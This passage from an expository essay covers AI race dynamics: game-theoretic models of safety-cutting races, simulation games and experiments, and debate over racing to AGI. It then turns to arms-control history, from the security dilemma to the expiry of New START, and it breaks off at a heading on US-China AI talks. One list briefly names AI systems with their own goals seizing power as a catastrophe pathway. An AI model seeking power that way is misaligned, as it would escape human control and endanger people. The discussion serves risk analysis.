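4. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference.
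5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the cut also adds a percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team gains by changing its safety level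 alone, and half of such races end in disaster.

In this version, the safety level with *n* teams is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Doubling the number of teams in the example from two to four would raise the risk from 50 to 75 per cent. Halving the enmity with two teams would reduce it to zero.

The results also depend on how much the teams know. When *μ* is 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

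| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception can occur when each team knows only its own capability. In that case just the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others, so adding teams can reduce the danger. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

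More surprisingly, the danger rises as the teams know more. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 both know that one leads the other by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it would prefer a chance of success of almost 70 per cent to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up gives up because it could match the leader's score only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

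Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell when cutting safety would help them win. A team may cut safety when it is already far ahead or hopelessly behind, and so take the risk for nothing. Each unit of safety it gives up therefore improves its chance of winning by less. Armstrong and colleagues call the tendency for more information to raise the risk "the curse of too much information". But more information sometimes lowers the risk. If *μ* and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when two teams know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

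Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects or agreed aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers. There may be many teams to merge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work. However, a programme with no chance of finishing first puts little pressure on the others. Enmity in the model depends only on how much a team minds a rival's success, so it could be high between two laboratories even if their directors were friends.

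The model's most important simplification is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team cannot respond when a rival speeds up, or slow down to see whether the rival does the same.

### A race without a finish line

Soon after the heads of several American AI firms spoke in favour of slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, firms can respond to each other continuously.

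In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a yearly rate of disaster that may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

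Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r*. A firm earns more by being ahead, but the race has no finish line.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the rate *g*, with no risk. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far behind to be worth the wait.

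In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose *r* is 0.15, *α* − *β* is 0.10, *g* is 0.5, and the firms both start at the threshold. If both pace, profits grow by 5 per cent a year without risk, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year but may end at any time, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times its current yearly profit, where *λ* is the hazard.

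| Yearly hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 |

At a hazard of 3 per cent a year, both firms in the model do better by racing, even though the chance of a disaster within 20 years is about 45 per cent. Neither would sign even a well-enforced contract to slow down, because they count only their own lost profits. The obstacle in that case is that most of the harm falls on other people. To slow the race, a government would have to make the firms bear more of that harm.

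### Why racing can persist when pacing is better for both

To find out what the firms will actually do, one needs *α* and *β* separately. Suppose they are 0.24 and 0.14. Slowing from full speed to the safe rate costs a firm 12 percentage points of yearly profit growth (0.5 × 0.24). If its rival slows as well, the firm recovers 7 of those points (0.5 × 0.14), because the rival's progress now hurts it less. A joint slowdown therefore costs each firm 5 points a year, and a slowdown alone costs 12. These two costs mark the boundaries between the model's three regions, in which each firm's choices depend only on where the firms and the safety threshold currently stand:

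| Yearly hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| 5% to 12% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 12% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

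A hazard of 10 per cent falls in the middle region. The next table shows the payoffs to two firms at that hazard if they start level and each must choose one speed forever. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10, 10 | 3.7, 12.5 |
| A races | 12.5, 3.7 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that paces alone gives up profit without becoming any safer, because the hazard depends on the frontier, which its rival is still advancing at full speed. Its future is worth 3.7, compared with 6.7 if it races too. So if each firm expects the other to race whatever happens, both race, although each would get 10 if both paced.

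As in other repeated dilemmas, the prospect of retaliation can change this. A firm that breaks away soon ends up in the race worth 6.7 and cannot get the 12.5. The danger of racing makes this retaliation harmful to the firm. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, the threat to race forever after any departure can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms value pacing at least as much as racing.

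Above the upper boundary, a firm that is ahead has reason to slow down even if its rival never will, because slowing down holds back the frontier and keeps the firm safe until the rival catches up. In the middle region, that temporary safety isn't worth the lost lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would lose about 1.5 per cent of its value by slowing down until the rival caught up. If the rival is willing to slow down once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. A leading firm in the middle region therefore needs to know what its rival will do after catching up.

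Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would be worthwhile at any hazard above 2 per cent. The incentive to pause also depends on how far safety has fallen behind when the firms consider stopping, because during a pause above the threshold they earn no growth and still face the hazard. At a hazard of 10 per cent, two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer to catch up, both would prefer to keep racing, so firms that delay a slowdown may lose the incentive to make one.

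### What rivals need to know

AI firms often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version of their model in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period and produces profit and risk only after deployment. In this version, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races afterwards.

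Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above and a hazard of 10 per cent, racing is so much worse than pacing that pacing remains an equilibrium until the delay exceeds about ten and a half years. At 6 per cent, racing is only slightly worse, and pacing stops being an equilibrium once the delay exceeds about a year and a half. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

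This is compatible with the curse of too much information because the two models concern different uses of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can only use this to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has kept to the safe speed and can respond if it has not. Openness about capabilities is therefore most dangerous when nobody can respond to a rival's conduct, as in a final sprint. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that races also tend to produce secrecy, and that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

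Fudenberg and Koh prove their results for two firms whose profits follow a convenient formula and who always know where the safety threshold is. In the climate experiments, cooperation usually collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, so the model may be too optimistic about pacing. The model also does not explain how firms that already expect each other to race would stop expecting it.

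### People in simulated races

The game *Intelligence Rising* gives some idea of how people behave in a race when they can talk, spy and threaten one another. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually played, two as the US and Chinese governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team could take two policy actions of any kind and divide its research effort among projects, and could keep either decision secret. The most advanced technology in the game was AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

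The company teams nearly always raced. They spent much time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often gave it low priority in their own research. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitators then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with significant research resources chose to defect.

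When a team in one of the 43 games was about to deploy the most powerful kind of AI, the facilitator nearly always offered it the option to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance is not a good explanation.

However, the designers built much of this behaviour into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams also had victory conditions, and a dice roll often decided whether a finished system was safe. Players had no career or family to lose if the roll went badly, and nobody could punish them for defecting once the game ended.

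The evidence is also less systematic than the number of games suggests. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for the rest, so words such as "usually" reflect their impressions. Many players came from groups already interested in the risks of AI. The games are more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

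Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a much simpler race and recorded every choice. Their design builds on models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but risk a setback of their own. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, each playing a company. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

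The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and players who drew received 50 each. Players also earned small amounts in each round, with more for Unsafe choices. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a game, each would get 59 units for certain. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61, 27 or 7 units, depending on the version. Both players were therefore much better off choosing Safe in the two riskier versions. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units even in the riskiest version.

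| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected units if both always choose Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 56% |

Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that they would be. Players' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. Players were somewhat less careful in a version, added later, where the maximum was 10 per cent.

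In analyses the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker, and only borderline statistically significant, in a regression that allowed for differences between pairs. A similar response to defection sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here it mostly sustained the race.

The finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. In one analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when they did not (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal.

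The setback also affected only the winner, whereas a global catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment therefore shows that people will take large risks with their own winnings to avoid losing, but it provides little evidence about how they would treat a danger to others.

### Does speed serve the racer?

These models assume that being ahead is worth something to the leader. Those who want their country to race to AGI make a much stronger claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view they oppose from four assumptions:

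1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever alone controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Someone else is racing already, or soon will be.

Many Americans who hold this view fear that China would use such an advantage to spread authoritarian rule. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended acquiring AGI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

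Supporters of racing also argue that if AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, a delay would mean more deaths and less wealth. They add that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and may eventually use them as assistants, so slowing AI down could slow safety work too. And if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a small lead might quickly become a large one.

The case for pacing is weaker if slowing down also slows safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate however fast the firms move. If a slowdown cut that rate from 0.5 to 0.2, the firms in the constant-hazard example would prefer pacing only at hazards above 8 per cent, up from 5 per cent.

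Armstrong's model also offers some support for the idea that a safety-minded developer should get ahead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. A responsible leader could in principle build up a lead and then use it to take precautions. The plan requires the leader to stop at that point, which no team in *Intelligence Rising* did. It also fails if rivals speed up in response to the leader's attempt to get ahead.

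Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Systems with goals of their own could seize power.
- Someone who controls an obedient system could misuse it.
- A state that expects to lose the race could start a war to prevent that.
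- Rapid disruptions could add up until society breaks down.
- People could gradually hand control to machines because their competitors do.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a critic who dismisses one still has to answer the others. Racing makes them worse by leaving less time for caution, and winning does not protect against most of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They argue that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less risk.

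*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that rushing to build AI isn't necessarily good for developers just because many of them are doing it. Chess champions might play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for draughts, but their strategy would be a mistake. Grace compares AI developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

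People use the supposed race as an excuse for imposing large risks on others, and for claiming that there is no point in asking rivals to stop. Grace points out that both excuses depend on speed being an advantage, not just on everyone being in a hurry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show how supporters of racing see the payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

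Suppose a lone racer gets 4 if its system works, joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, and a disaster is worth 0. Racing alone then beats joint restraint only if the chance of disaster is below 25 per cent. If a disaster is worth −20, the chance has to be below about 4 per cent. Those who model the race as a prisoner's dilemma and those who model it as a stag hunt disagree mainly about whether a lone lead is still worth more to the leader than joint restraint, after counting the disasters that the leader's own speed might cause. If it is not, the race is a stag hunt.

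If a rival were certain to race, racing would still be the best reply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified in that case, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a country's conduct affects what its rival does.

Grace's comparison is less convincing here because a country that stops building AI can still be harmed by a global disaster that starts elsewhere, whereas a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the firm that paced alone faced the same hazard as its racing rival and earned less. Grace's point applies best when each additional racer adds to the risk, or when a country is well ahead and has the weakest excuse for racing because its own speed sets the level of danger.

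The payoff of 0 for losing could also change. If the winner could not or would not dominate the loser, holding back alone might be worth 2.5, more than the 2 from a joint race. If a lone lead were also worth less than joint restraint, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. After running their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more willing to accept a Chinese lead, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to think that such a guarantee, covering both democratic and non-democratic governments, was critical to a good outcome.

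## Distrust and relative advantage between states in arms control

A promise by the winner of a race to leave the loser alone helps only if the loser can rely on it. Rival governments have bargained over similar promises for decades in arms control, which means limiting weapons by agreement with the states most likely to use them. They seldom agree, even though they share an interest in such limits, which save both sides money and may make war less likely.

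Commentators often use "distrust" for three different obstacles to arms control. In a security dilemma, two governments both want peace but fail to recognise this in each other. In a dispute over relative gains, they understand each other, but one refuses a deal because the other would gain more. In a commitment problem, each believes the other's promise today but doubts that it will hold in ten years. Convincing evidence of peaceful aims would end a security dilemma but not the other two problems. A government that objects to the terms needs a more even bargain, and one that worries about its rival's future leaders needs protection in case they break the promise.

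### Defence that looks like preparation for attack

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If a government buys tanks because it fears invasion, its neighbour sees that they could be used to invade and buys its own, which the first government takes as proof that it was right to worry.

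Jervis argues that the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Most dangerous, because peaceful states must arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but each side can be safe at moderate cost |
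| They look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay, so peaceful states need warning | Safest |

If two rival states must each spend $2 to offset every $1 the other adds, an extra $1 billion from one leads the other to add $2 billion, then the first to add $4 billion, and so on without limit. If offsetting each dollar takes only 50 cents, the responses shrink to $500 million, then $250 million, and total extra spending stays below $2 billion.

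It can be hard to tell what a weapon is for, even when its owner calls it defensive. A missile shield threatens nobody by itself, but a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences to two sites each, accepting that both would be safer if each remained exposed to the other's missiles.

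Some states are planning to attack, and reassuring them is a mistake. Jervis did not claim that every arms race is a misunderstanding. The security dilemma is hard to escape because a government has to choose a policy before it knows whether its rival is frightened or aggressive.

### When a rival gains more

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states care about relative gains because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Suppose two states each subtract 0.7 of the other's gain from their own. A state would refuse a deal in which it gained 3 and its rival gained 5, because it would value the deal at 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. If they split the gains equally, each would gain 4 and value the deal at 1.2. The obstacle in this case is how the gains are divided, and neither inspectors nor proof of good intentions would remove it.

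The same weight can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 0.7 of the other side's payoff from each entry in the earlier stag hunt table gives:

| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1.2, 1.2 | −2.1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −2.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

A now does better by defecting, whatever B does. This is true at any weight above 0.25, because joint restraint, originally worth 4 to A, is then worth less than the 3 A gets from defecting alone. Two governments that otherwise needed only to trust each other would also need enforcement if they cared moderately about relative position.

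Robert Powell (1991) replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that relative gains can matter even to states that don't care about them for their own sake. In his model each state wants only the most for itself, but a rival that gains more from a deal may be able to use the difference in a later attack. If the two extra units in the example let the rival take 4 from its partner by force, the deal is worth −1 to the partner. If the rival would lose so much in a war that it would never start one, the deal is worth 3. Powell's argument suggests that the parties can make the gains harder to turn into military power instead of evening them out.

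Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less as the number of states grows. Suppose a state has ten equally important rivals and values a deal at its own gain minus 0.7 times their average gain. If a deal gives the state 3 and one rival 5, the rivals' average gain is only 0.5, so the state values the deal at 2.65 and accepts. Snidal's argument is weakest when two states are far more powerful than the rest, as in the Cold War.

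The objection is also weaker when both sides face the same catastrophe. Suppose the deal of 3 and 5 would also spare each side an equally bad disaster. Each side counts only 0.3 of that benefit, after subtracting 0.7 for its rival's equal share, so the refusing state accepts once avoiding the disaster is worth more than about 1.7 to each. A government that weighs its rival's gains this heavily can therefore still agree to prevent a large enough common loss, provided it believes in the danger.

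### Promises that future governments must keep

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how states that do not misunderstand each other can still fail to settle a dispute because no authority will enforce their agreement. Suppose a state receives benefits worth 5 a year while it keeps a weapon. If it gave the weapon up, it would receive 7 a year if its neighbour left it alone, but 3 if the neighbour took advantage. It should disarm only if it thinks the neighbour is at least 50% likely to leave it alone. Inspecting the neighbour's arsenal helps little, because a later government might break the promise.

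Ukraine is the usual example of the risk of giving up weapons in exchange for promises. After the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept operational control of them. Ukraine transferred them to Russia, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had fully met its commitments, but the memorandum included no penalty for violations.

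Disarming in several small steps is safer than disarming in one large one. If each side gives up a tenth of its weapons at a time, a side that cheats on one step gains only a tenth of the advantage before the other side stops disarming. This approach fails when the last tenth of the weapons is worth more than all the rest, as it may be with nuclear weapons, or when a small hidden lead can grow quickly into a large one.

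### What inspectors see

Inspection often makes arms control agreements harder to reach, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who see enough to prove that a state is complying may also see where its forces are, how they work and what they lack. A rival could use that knowledge to attack or to plan a better weapon. A deal needs inspection thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so thorough that it endangers the inspected state, and there may be no level that meets both conditions.

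The following example is simpler than their model but follows the same reasoning. Suppose that, for each side, an unrestrained arms race is worth 0, keeping a deal is worth 6, cheating undetected is worth 10, and being caught cheating is worth −2. If inspection catches a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth 10 − 12*p* on average, so cheating is no better than keeping the deal once *p* reaches one third. Inspection also exposes secrets, whether or not a state cheats. If this exposure subtracts 9*p* from each side's total, the deal is better than an arms race until *p* reaches two thirds.

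| Undetected cheating is worth | Exposure costs | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* each side accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9*p* | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 24*p* | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 24*p* | 11% | 25% |

No deal is possible in the middle row, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. The last row shows that a deal can become possible without better inspectors, because lighter inspection is enough when successful cheating brings a smaller advantage.

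Coe and Vaynman looked for this trade-off in three rivalries: the great powers between the world wars, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. They estimate that these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's spending on arms over two centuries. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons in 1991, yet for years it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Saddam Hussein did not want Iran to learn how weak he was. He also feared that the inspectors would help the United States find targets, and American intelligence agencies did use the inspections to gather information about his security services.

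Combining these accounts gives four conditions for a lasting deal:

1. Each side prefers the deal to arming, after allowing for what its rival gains.
2. Each can detect cheating while it still has time to respond.
3. Inspection costs neither side more security than the deal provides.
4. No stage of the deal leaves a side that has kept its word at the mercy of one that hasn't.

### Control or disarmament first

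In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and had about nine of them. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority's inspectors could enter any country. Violators would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

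Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would discuss control afterwards, and the veto would stay. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

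The Baruch and Gromyko plans for controlling atomic weapons each set out steps in an order that put one side at a disadvantage. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even after disarming, the United States would still have known how to make a bomb.

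A timetable in which both sides moved together might have settled who had to act first, but it probably would not have been enough to secure an agreement. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and could not reach American cities with its bombers. Secrecy was one of its few military advantages, so it had unusually much to lose from inspection. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, ten months before Baruch spoke. Historians still argue over whether either government wanted its own proposal to succeed.

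### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons.

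The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

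Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. If so, a security dilemma contributed to the violation, because without inspections the Americans had no good way to prove they were complying. But the Soviet leadership also broke a treaty it had signed, with little risk of being caught, as the model above predicts when *p* is close to zero.

In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. The visits to civilian sites went ahead, including Russian visits to American pharmaceutical plants, but the process stalled when Russia would not open its military laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and permit investigations of suspected breaches. The United States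 rejected it in July 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk.

These complaints conflict, since inspectors who see more catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. Together they amount to a claim that biology belongs in the middle row of the table. The claim has some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same equipment, a small laboratory can do dangerous work, and a company may have good reason to hide a valuable strain of microbe. But the objection was also convenient. Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been doing secret biodefence research, including building a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether anyone would notice. The government called this work defensive, but as Jervis's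 account suggests, a foreign inspector might have had trouble distinguishing it from offensive work.

### Agreements between enemies

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. They had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but detectors of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most. The treaty instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each government could detect from outside the others' borders.

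The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could detect them from outside each other's territory. They therefore needed no inspectors and revealed almost nothing to each other. The treaty also put neither side at much of a disadvantage, since both could keep testing underground. It ended most radioactive fallout from testing but did not stop the arms race, and both countries carried out hundreds more underground tests. France and China, which were behind and wanted to catch up, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere.

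A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, backed by a worldwide network of sensors. It has never formally taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion. Better detectors had made tests easier to notice from abroad, which raised *p* without exposing anyone's bomb designs.

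The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together because each feared that more countries, including the other's allies, would acquire nuclear weapons. They gained roughly equally from limiting that spread. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. International inspectors count nuclear material in civilian plants, where a state that isn't making bombs has few military secrets to lose.

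In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explain the whole difference. Some governments gave up the idea because an ally promised to protect them, others because a bomb would have been expensive. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and inspectors later gained wider powers as a result. India refused to join the treaty because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Stricter inspection would not have removed this obstacle for countries in India's position, because the terms would still have been unequal.

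### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It shows how carefully designed inspections can meet both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the host had covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged data, notified each other when they moved missiles, and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites.

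Inspections under New START stopped for reasons unrelated to their quality. The United States and Russia paused visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. A state has no reason to continue inspections if it expects to lose more by helping its enemy than by ending them, even if the inspectors can see very little.

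New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, without binding limits. President Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty, and he has long wanted China to take part. In a declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three countries repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits on weapons. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, carried the objection that three-way arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

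The relative sizes of the three arsenals explain why both China and the United States object to three-way limits. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in early 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. A freeze at those levels would make China's inferiority permanent. But if all three accepted an equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, each would face up to 3,100 held by the other two. Snidal argues that concerns about relative gains ease as the number of participants grows, but a government that expects two of its rivals to act together would still have those concerns.

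### American and Chinese talks on AI

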